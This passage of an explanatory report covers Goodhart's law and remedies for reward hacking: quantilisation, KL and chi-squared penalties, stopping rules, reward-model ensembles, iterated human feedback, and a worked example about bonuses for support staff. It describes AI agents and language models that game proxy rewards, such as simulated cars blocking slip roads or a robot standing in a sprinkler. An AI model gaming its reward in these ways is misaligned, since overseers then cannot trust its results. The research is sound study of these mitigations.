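The rule stops training as soon as the score on at least one goal within θ of the proxy could fall. Without it, the score on the true goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. With it, the score never fell from its peak, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world. Scores on most goals within θ would have kept rising, so the rule can lose reward even when the proxy is sound.

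The rule depends on an upper limit for the angle θ. Too high a limit stops training sooner than necessary, while one that is too low can leave the result as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues could calculate θ because they had created both rewards. They suggest that other developers estimate it from the amount of data behind the reward, or by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. The rule also requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each state, which is hard to estimate outside small environments.

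### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Quantilisation limits how hard a system optimises by choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

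The method starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those experienced human traders would come up with. It ranks the plans by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q. Write p(a) for the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution. The plans in the best fraction have total probability q, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all other plans become impossible. Plan a's new probability is therefore at most p(a)/q.

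Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is zero or more. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a).

Quantilisation multiplies the expected harm of the trusted distribution by at most 1/q, or ten times when q = 0.1. Suppose one human plan in 10,000 causes a crash that costs £1 billion, so the expected harm is £100,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then has an expected harm of at most £1 million, however highly the proxy ranks the plans that cause the crash. A system that always takes the top plan could cause the crash every time.

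The derivation makes no assumption about the tails of the error, or about whether the error depends on the goal. But it requires a trusted distribution that is already fairly safe, and it applies to plans chosen as a whole. If a system chose one step at a time with q = 0.1, each step could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 10. After five steps, the sequence could be 100,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

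A limit on harm doesn't guarantee an improvement on the baseline. Suppose human plans have an average proxy profit of 10 and an average harm of 1, and the best tenth have an average proxy profit of 30. A quantiliser that picks at random from that tenth does, on average, at most ten times the harm of the human plans. If the goal is profit minus harm, the human plans average 9 and the quantiliser averages at least 30 − 10 = 20. If the average harm is 3 instead, the human plans average 7 and the quantiliser is only guaranteed to average at least 30 − 30 = 0.

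The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. If one human plan in 10,000 is brilliant, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a brilliant plan, even if the proxy ranks brilliant plans highest.

### Penalising KL divergence

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

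average proxy reward − β × KL divergence.

Suppose the original model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the average score by d requires a KL divergence of at least d²/2, so with a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence, the best increase is d = 1/β. With β = 0.5, the average rises by 2 at a KL divergence of 2. With β = 0.25, it rises by 4 at a KL divergence of 8. If the proxy is sound, the stricter penalty gives up half of the larger gain.

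Kwa and colleagues prove that their result for strict selection also holds for this penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model's proxy reward can rise by any amount with almost no KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the reward error on the original model's answers exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. A new model gives the same answers as the original, except that with probability 10/t it gives one whose reward error exceeds t.

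| Error exceeds (t) | Share of answers replaced | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. The logarithm grows slowly, so the model can make a rare answer with an enormous reward much more likely while adding little to the divergence. Replacing 10 with a larger number in the example would give a larger gain, and a high enough t would still make the divergence tiny.

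As with extreme selection, the goal in this example ends up at its baseline, not below it, because nearly all the answers are the same as before and, if errors are independent of quality, the replacements are of average quality too. A small KL divergence limits the damage even when errors depend on quality. If the goal is a score from 0 to 1, its average cannot change by more than √(KL/2), so at a KL divergence of 0.02 it falls by at most 0.1. At a KL divergence of 2, this limit reaches 1, the full range of the score, and so no longer provides any protection.

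The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They are more worried about developers who keep adjusting β to hold the KL divergence fixed. A model that already exploits an error can then gain more reward by making the exploit more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

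They also searched one public reward model for text with unusually high scores. Their best find was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against heavy tails in that reward model, although no search can cover all possible text. Developers can also rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can do harm too. A trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

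### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a different penalty with a guarantee relative to a base policy, which is an existing way of behaving, such as typical human driving. They count a reward as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the goal across the states the base policy visits and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy achieves less of the goal than the base policy does.

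Their penalty uses chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of how often the new policy visits each state and action to how often the old policy did, then subtracts 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. A state that becomes 1,000 times as common counts as 999 in the chi-squared divergence and 6.9 in the KL divergence. In the table above, the chi-squared divergence therefore grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

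With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, the theorem is

goal gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

This is because the proxy equals r times the goal plus an error that, under the base policy, is uncorrelated with the goal and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how often the policy visits each state can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the goal.

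The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, because its gain and divergence are both zero. A policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore gives it a value of at least zero, so performance cannot fall below the baseline. Performance may still fall from a peak, and the theorem does not guarantee that any improvement is available.

Quantilisation is easy to calculate because choosing from the best fraction q gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1. The table assumes normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.9.

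| Fraction q | Proxy gain | Guaranteed goal gain | Goal gain if errors are also normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | None | 2.40 |

Someone who wants the best guarantee would choose from roughly the top fifth. If the errors turn out to be normally distributed, they would forgo about half the gain available from the top hundredth. At q = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a gain only if the correlation is above 0.81.

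The theorem sets the strength of the penalty at √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine, which Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule also uses. Both methods need an estimate of how well the proxy matches the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues' method can use an estimate made from the base policy's behaviour before any optimisation, because the penalty keeps the new policy close to that behaviour.

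The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same state, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compared the states patients reach would catch this. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

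Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that the motorway flowed freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In the diabetes simulator, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin.
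- For a chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the goal.
- In a grid world, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler from which every plant looked watered.

The table gives the goal reached in each, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Training on the goal itself |
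|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five settings, performance on the goal ended below the baseline without a penalty and above it with the chi-squared penalty. The penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the goal itself in traffic and diabetes, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulator.

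Chi-squared penalties did not always work better than KL penalties. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result, −10.24, and on the chatbot the results of the two penalties differed by less than the variation between training runs. Nearly all the gain in the diabetes task came from penalising states instead of actions, while most of the gain in the tomato task came from replacing KL with chi-squared.

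These figures come from the penalty strength that worked best on the goal, and a developer who cannot measure the goal could not choose the strength by that test. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to estimate the divergence with a second neural network, so the theorem applies only approximately. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

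### Adding what the proxy leaves out

The proxy in the earlier recommendation algorithm example omitted content diversity and community well-being, and the goal started at 17, peaked at 20 and ended at 14.1. If the designers add diversity to the proxy, revenue, engagement and diversity end at 5.77 each and well-being at zero. The goal is then 17.3, slightly above where it started but well short of 20. Adding well-being too would remove the remaining loss.

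Neth discusses a method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy never has to include every feature at once. At each stage it includes only the features that currently contribute most and least to the goal per unit of resource, while the other features stay fixed. Optimising the proxy then moves resources to where they contribute more to the goal, and under their assumptions the process reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that the method requires measuring every feature and its effect on the goal, and that people use proxies because they can't do this.

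Adding a feature can also make a harmless proxy worse if the feature has the wrong weight. In Neth's example of a harmless proxy, the goal is x + 2y and there are 5 units to divide between x and y. Maximising y alone gives the best result, a goal value of 10. If a cautious designer adds x to the proxy with the same weight as y, every division of the units has the same proxy value, and the goal value could be anywhere from 5 to 10.

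*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests Dynalize, a method that checks for bad habits in a language model's answers during training and adds penalties for them. In counselling and creative writing tasks, it allowed longer training and produced better answers than training with the reward model alone. Without the penalties, patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most answers. Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it appears in the answers, so these results are better evidence for delaying the fall in answer quality than for preventing it.

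### Putting floors under omitted features

A floor limits how much of an omitted feature the optimiser can trade away. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty both start at 3, and the goal is 6. Maximising happiness leads to these results.

| Floor under beauty | Final happiness | Final goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

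A floor of 2 is just enough to prevent harm relative to the baseline, and a floor of 3 brings the goal close to its maximum of 6.64. A floor of 4 takes too many resources away from happiness. In the harmless proxy example, a floor of 2 under x would reduce the goal from 10 to 8.

These results come from a model in which the floor applies to the feature itself. A ministry that requires two hours of history a week sets a floor on hours, which schools can meet with poor lessons. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in machine learning replace the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing the right constraints. A floor can stop a feature from falling if someone can measure it and has thought to protect it, but the optimiser can still sacrifice other features.

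### Combining several reward models

A model that exploits an error in one reward model may not score well on others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine scores from several reward models: taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three reward models give one answer 7, 7 and 2, and another answer 5, 5 and 5. The average favours the first answer and the lowest score favours the second. If the 2 was a mistake, the more cautious rule of taking the lowest score rejects the better answer.

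*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble shared some errors. Ensembles whose models differed from the start of training did better than those whose models differed only in the final stage.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as having

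J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. In this formula that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another imperfect judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that all the others share.

They also prove a limit on how far the winner's score overstates its quality when an ensemble picks the best of K answers. For light-tailed errors, the limit grows with the square root of the product of the variance and log K. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1.5 therefore lets K rise to the power of 1.5 without raising the limit. An ensemble that does this has the same limit when choosing among 1,000 answers as a single judge has when choosing among 100. The limit still grows with K, so the problem returns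 with enough optimisation.

Disagreement between the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives long answers 2 points too many, the scores are the same as if long answers really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases.

In a test on school-level maths problems, Afrin and Shihab used judges to choose among 32 answers to each question from a small language model. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the questions, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct answer to choose from. Five judges did better than one by about 3 percentage points, but the margin of error was almost as large as the gain. Using five judges also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the answers. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not reliably pick better answers than the plain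 average. Only 3 per cent of the language model's answers were correct, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

When a single reward model would have been good enough, the extra ones mostly waste computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to reduce this waste, such as reward models that share most of their network.

### Collecting new human judgments

A reward model learns from people's judgments of the original model's answers, so it may be unreliable on the different answers that training produces. Developers can ask people to judge the new answers, retrain the reward model and repeat.

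*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining a small reward model and optimising a language model against it. In each round, a large reward model, used in place of people, compared pairs of the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The decline from over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the small reward models became more accurate. With most methods the improvements tailed off after three rounds, and with every method a small decline remained after four. Training each reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones.

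Training can resume from the latest language model or restart from the original. Restarting was more reliable, because bad behaviour learned in an early round often persisted in later ones, but it limited how far optimisation could go. If the proxy is sound, restarting would discard useful training, and the new judgments would cost money but barely improve the reward model.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports that retraining the reward model on the bad habits Dynalize had found did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, rising from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. Average accuracy can hide a serious error on the few answers that optimisation favours.

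Which answers people judge also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Afrin and Shihab, includes a comparison method in which people judge the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. Afrin and Shihab argue that this tends to miss errors that all the models share. They cite an earlier study in which choosing answers by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. A developer should therefore have people judge at least some high-scoring answers picked at random.

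### Knowing when the goal is falling

Every remedy here requires measuring the goal in some way that the optimiser has not influenced. Developers need these measurements to estimate the angle θ or the correlation r, to establish that a trusted distribution is safe, and to find the errors that reward models share.

Neth considers a modest approach that requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and look for a better one. Even this can be difficult, because some effects, such as those of dropping history lessons, may take years to appear. A comparison group helps to separate them from the effects of other causes, but it does not make them appear sooner.

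Small declines also take a lot of data to detect. A developer needs about 2,200 audit questions at each stage of training for a fall from 60 to 57 per cent correct to be twice the typical error in measuring it. Guarantees can require far more data. Afrin and Shihab devised a certificate that gives an upper limit on how much quality an ensemble's choices can lose. This limit was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers to maths problems, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

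## Choosing a remedy when both failures are possible

When an organisation finds a fault in its measure, it can choose among these remedies more easily if it knows whether lost information and active harm are separate failures. Some researchers describe them as milder and more severe stages of one process, but they could also be separate outcomes, either of which can occur alone. Other writers classify failures by cause instead.

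### Stages of one process

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimising a proxy further is useless and strong when it is harmful. These terms suggest a scale, which Maier and colleagues make explicit. They write that the picture "progressively worsens", from benign to weak to strong, as the discrepancy between proxy and goal becomes heavier-tailed relative to the goal.

This ordering compares different kinds of error, not stages that a single measure passes through. With normally distributed errors, scores lose almost all their power to rank the selected schools while mean learning keeps rising, so harm never follows the loss of information. In the teaching-hours example, learning falls while the hours still predict it perfectly, so the harm occurs without any earlier loss of information.

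John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, make a better case for a single process, which they call proxy failure. They argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal whenever high values are rewarded and many ways of raising the proxy don't depend on the goal. Some actions advance only the goal, some raise only the proxy, and some do both. Rewarding the proxy is meant to encourage actions that do both, but it also encourages those that raise only the proxy, possibly at the expense of those that advance only the goal.

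Good reading lessons raise both learning and test scores, drilling raises only scores, and history lessons raise only learning. A school can drill without cutting history, or cut history without drilling, so the same pressure can produce two different failures. John and colleagues accept that the pressure need not lead to failure, and that some proxies stay informative even while they inflate. They also say it is unclear what a formal model of their mechanism would look like.

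### Separate outcomes

The drilling and narrowing examples at the start show that each failure can occur alone. But the two are harder to separate when a proxy is used only to guide a choice. Suppose the magazine with the vocabulary test is hiring one of two applicants, who know 50 and 70 per cent of the words at the test's level. With a secret test, it picks the stronger applicant 97 per cent of the time, so its new intern knows about 69 per cent of the words on average. If all 40 words leak, the magazine is choosing at random and the average drops to 60 per cent. It gets weaker interns on average, although neither applicant knows fewer words than before.

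A magazine that wants to hire good interns will do so less well once its test stops informing, and anyone who relies on a measure for decisions should expect some loss when this happens. Active harm is different because it continues even if the decision-maker ignores the scores. The magazine would do no worse by tossing a coin, so its test has only stopped helping. If a ministry never looked at its schools' scores but went on paying head teachers for them, pupils would still have no history lessons. To stop that harm, the ministry has to change what people are trying to achieve.

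### Four causes

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures into four types by cause. It expands on Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates the types using the correlation between height and basketball skill.

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy also selects for luck and other errors. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who in the post's example is 6 feet 3 inches tall.
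- **Extremal:** the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall and needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that doesn't affect the goal as expected. Practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller.
- **Adversarial:** people with different aims respond to the use of the proxy. Aspiring professional players might lie about their height.

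Each type can lead to more than one outcome.

| Type | Effect on information | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Falls among the selected cases | Usually rises, but can return to the baseline if errors have heavy tails |
| Extremal | Old predictions fail, though a new relationship may be just as close | Can fall from its peak or below the baseline |
| Causal | Often lost | May not change, or may change through side effects |
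| Adversarial | Often lost, especially if some people manipulate more than others | May not change, or may fall well below the baseline |

*Goodhart Taxonomy* includes a mathematical example of the extremal type. Proxy and goal are correlated, but no case can lie outside a circle centred on the average. At the highest proxy value the circle allows, the goal is exactly average. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 before the limit applies and the circle has a radius of 3 standard deviations. The goal then averages about 1.45 among cases with a proxy value of 2.1, and 0 at the maximum of 3. The goal loses everything it gained but doesn't fall below the baseline, whereas it does in the teaching-hours example, which is also extremal.

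The causal type also varies in whether it harms the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an "intermediary intervention", in which someone changes a variable on the path from goal to proxy. This can raise the proxy and cut its link with the goal without affecting the goal. But they warn that pushing further on a common cause of the proxy and the goal can be counterproductive.

Knowing the type therefore doesn't replace measuring the outcome, and writers don't always agree on the type. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names adversarial behaviour as the main mechanism behind the original law. This fits the corset, which banks evaded on purpose, but not the failure of the M3 equation after 1971, which followed from the authorities' own reform and looks more like the causal type. The Bank of England could not have learned from either label whether its policy was causing job losses.

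Some authors now use the 2018 paper's names for causes to describe outcomes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines regressional failure as a correlation that degrades under optimisation, and extremal failure as a point beyond which more optimisation makes the true objective worse. One of its extremal examples is a programmer's target for test coverage, the share of code that automatic tests run, which leads to tests that run the code without checking anything. In the 2018 paper's terms, this is closer to manipulation, because tests can check nothing even when coverage isn't unusually high.

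Causes can also be divided in ways other than the four types. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz traces every failure to a mistake about how an action, the goal and its measurement are related. People can be wrong about which variables affect which, the shape of the relationship, or the random variation in it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal failures require no such mistake. For example, if a company builds many windmills where it has measured strong winds, the windmills slow the wind and the old measurements no longer apply, even if the company fully understands this.

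The two accounts disagree about causes here because one counts a loss of information as a failure and the other counts only a worse result. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship. For Mateusz, a failure occurs only when the result disappoints us and we see that we should have acted differently. If a company expected the winds to slow and still built the best number of windmills, its measure would be outdated, but it would have no reason to regret its decision.

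An organisation needs to know the outcome to judge what is at stake and how soon to act, and the cause to help it choose a remedy that will work.

### "Economic" and "machine-learning" failures

The claim about information comes from economics, and the best-known statement of the claim about harm comes from machine learning. Each field has studied both failures, however, so naming the failures after the fields would be misleading. Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 model, in which pay for one task draws effort away from another, came three decades before Sohl-Dickstein's essay. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a closely related proof by Wang and Huang that when the signal used to evaluate an AI agent covers only some aspects of quality, an agent that optimises the signal must put too little effort into the rest.

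Hennessy and Goodhart's paper on machine learning is about the information lost when manipulated data bias an algorithm's predictions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) similarly argues that once developers optimise for an AI benchmark, the score "increasingly measures the optimization process itself" instead of the capability it was designed to detect.

Machine learning papers sometimes state one claim in the wording of the other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adopts a definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, in which optimising an imperfect proxy strictly lowers the true reward. It then explains this with the sentence about a measure ceasing to be a good measure, although that sentence isn't about the goal getting worse. The field labels reasonably reflect the history, but they can mislead someone diagnosing a failure. An AI developer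 who looks only for harm may trust a leaked benchmark, and a ministry that worries only about unreliable scores may overlook the lost history lessons.

### How one failure affects the other

Lost information can hide harm. If scores no longer reflect learning, they can reach a record high while learning falls. In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, the independent researcher Milind Watve argues that this happens in science. His example is type 2 diabetes research, which he says has failed to prevent or cure the disease, while papers, grants and lifetime achievement awards still count as success. His judgment of the field is sweeping, and he doesn't show that its publication targets caused the failure. But if the research has failed as he says, the usual measures of scientific success would not show it.

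Acting on an uninformative measure can also cause harm. Reliance on the sterling M3 figures in 1980, for example, may have kept interest rates too high. The harm can also grow over time. If a company promotes the staff who are best at inflating their figures and lets them train new recruits, the habit will spread.

When a proxy stays informative while the goal falls, the usual checks don't reveal the problem. In the narrowing example, a ministry that tests each year whether high-scoring schools still teach better than low-scoring ones would find that they do. It might then conclude that the scores are sound and raise the bonus.

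The same behaviour can cause both failures. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi, who feared plague, paid a reward for each rat's tail. John and colleagues recount that people soon began to breed rats for their tails. The number of tails was then a poor measure of how many wild rats had died, and the breeding worked against the aim of having fewer rats. When the programme ended, the rat population surged because the breeders released their worthless rats.

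### What each remedy does for each failure

| Remedy | Lost information | Active harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give the measure less weight | Helps, because people have less reason to manipulate it | Helps, because the incentive is weaker |
| Hide or renew the test | Helps, as long as people can't predict the new questions | Doesn't stop harm from another target |
| Stop optimising | Doesn't make the old scores trustworthy | Usually halts the fall |
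| Collect fresh judgments of optimised outputs | Helps for a time | Helps for a time |
| Add what the proxy leaves out | Helps if the addition is hard to manipulate | Helps if the addition has the right weight |

Giving the measure less weight is the only remedy in the table that needs no diagnosis, so it is a sensible first step while an organisation investigates. However, people then make less use of a proxy that may be sound, and the remedy seldom removes either failure completely.

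A secret audit remains trustworthy, but it can give false comfort because it reveals damage without preventing it. If head teachers' pay still depends on the official reading score, schools have as much reason as before to drop history lessons.

Stopping has the opposite limitation. Once the ministry ends the bonus, schools have no new reason to cut history, but the scores from the bonus years are still inflated by unknown and unequal amounts. Anyone who uses them to choose a school or promote a head teacher will repeat the mistake. Stopping may not reverse the harm either, since a school cannot immediately rehire the history teachers it let go. In Hanoi, stopping made things worse, which is a reason to ask first what people will do with whatever they built up to meet the target.

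Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments helps with both failures, because the proxy then predicts quality better and no longer rewards the faults that judges have noticed. Further optimisation can produce new faults, so the judging has to continue. Wolf and colleagues still saw a small decline after four rounds.

The best remedy can depend on the cause. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that if the problem is only regressional, people should still choose the option with the highest proxy value, because it is still the best bet. They need a second measure with independent errors only to estimate how good that option is. Weakening the selection would lose part of the gain. For extremal problems, the paper instead recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value that is not too far from familiar cases. Against adversaries it suggests secrecy, but adds that we understand very little about this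 type.

When harm is the main concern, limiting optimisation may be better than giving up the proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information about the goal a proxy can contain, some proxy lets an agent of sufficiently limited capability improve on the present outcome. A sufficiently capable agent makes the outcome worse than it is now unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. The result shows only that a suitable proxy exists. An organisation's current proxy may not be suitable, so the organisation still has to measure the goal as it optimises the proxy harder.

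### An example: paying support staff by tickets closed

Suppose a software company employs 200 people to handle customers' requests for help, called tickets. It wants to solve customers' problems, and is considering paying staff a bonus for each ticket they close. It first tries the bonus on 100 staff chosen at random and leaves the others on fixed pay. It also assigns tickets at random, 100 per person each month.

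For the audit measure, the company phones a random sample of customers three weeks after their tickets arrive and asks whether the problem is solved. Nobody's pay depends on the answers. The company draws the sample from all tickets, open or closed, so that staff can't keep a difficult case out of the figures by leaving it open.

The company checks whether closures are still informative by splitting each group into the half that closed the most tickets and the half that closed the fewest, then comparing how many problems each half solved. The table shows three possible results of the trial, with invented figures per 100 tickets.

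| | Tickets closed | Problems solved | Solved by the half closing most | Solved by the half closing fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 70 | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| Bonus: information lost | 85 | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| Bonus: service worse | 85 | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| Bonus: both | 85 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Some staff now close a ticket after their first reply and keep working on it, while others wait until the customer confirms that the problem is solved. Customers still get the same service, but the number of closures no longer shows who is good at the job. The company should end the bonus, because it is paying for 15 extra closures and getting no extra solutions. It could also count a ticket as closed only when the customer confirms it, which might make the figures informative again. It should not use closures to decide promotions until call-backs show that this change has worked.

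**Service is worse, but the measure is still predictive.** All the staff in the bonus group save time by sending standard replies instead of investigating. Those who solve the most problems still close the most tickets, but the group solves 10 fewer problems per 100 tickets than the other group, which leaves another 1,000 customers a month without a solution. The company should end this bonus at once. It can still use closures to see who in the group needs training, but not to compare the two groups, because the bonus group closes more tickets and solves fewer problems. A smaller bonus might be better than none, but the company would need to test it on a third group to find out.

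If staff rush and some also close tickets early, both failures are present. The company should end the bonus to protect customers. Because that would not make the closure figures from the trial usable, it should also set them aside, along with any promotions or warnings it was planning to base on them.

In all three results the proxy rises by the same 15 tickets, so closures alone cannot tell them apart. A widening gap between proxy and goal is not enough either. Sahoo and Shenk proposed a measure of this gap, which they call the regret gap:

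gain in proxy − α × gain in goal,

where α puts the two on a common scale. Using the difference between the groups as the gain, and an α of 1, the regret gap is 15 in the first result and 25 in the other two. But if the bonus had raised closures by 15 and solved problems by 5, the regret gap would still be 10, even though customers were better off. The company has to look at the change in solved problems itself.

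#### When the sample is too small

With 400 call-backs in each group, the difference in problems solved has a typical error of about 3.5 per 100 tickets. A fall of 10 per 100 is nearly three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same calls give much weaker evidence about whether closures still identify the company's best staff. That depends on how the gap between the two halves changed, from 12 under fixed pay to 2 under the bonus, and each half has only 200 call-backs. The change of 10 has a typical error of about 7, so it could easily be chance. Reducing this error to 3.5 would take 1,600 call-backs per group. The company may therefore know that service has got worse well before it knows whether closures are still informative. It should then end the bonus without waiting to find out, and avoid relying on closures in the meantime.

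Now suppose it has made only 60 call-backs per group and finds that the bonus group solved 5 fewer problems per 100 tickets. The typical error in this estimate is about 9, so the true effect could plausibly be from 23 fewer to 13 more. A manager could accurately report no statistically significant decline, but that would not justify extending the bonus to everyone.

The company could halve the bonus while it collects more data, since this helps with either failure and is easy to reverse. It should also put off promotions and dismissals that depend on closures. If the bonus was working, the company would lose part of the benefit for a few weeks. At £5 a call, reaching 400 call-backs per group would cost another £3,400.

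Managers could also read a random sample of closed tickets. If staff closed 20 out of 50 before dealing with the problem, managers will know that staff are manipulating the figures, but they still won't know how many problems go unsolved. They could immediately tighten the rule for closing tickets, and decide about the bonus after making the calls.
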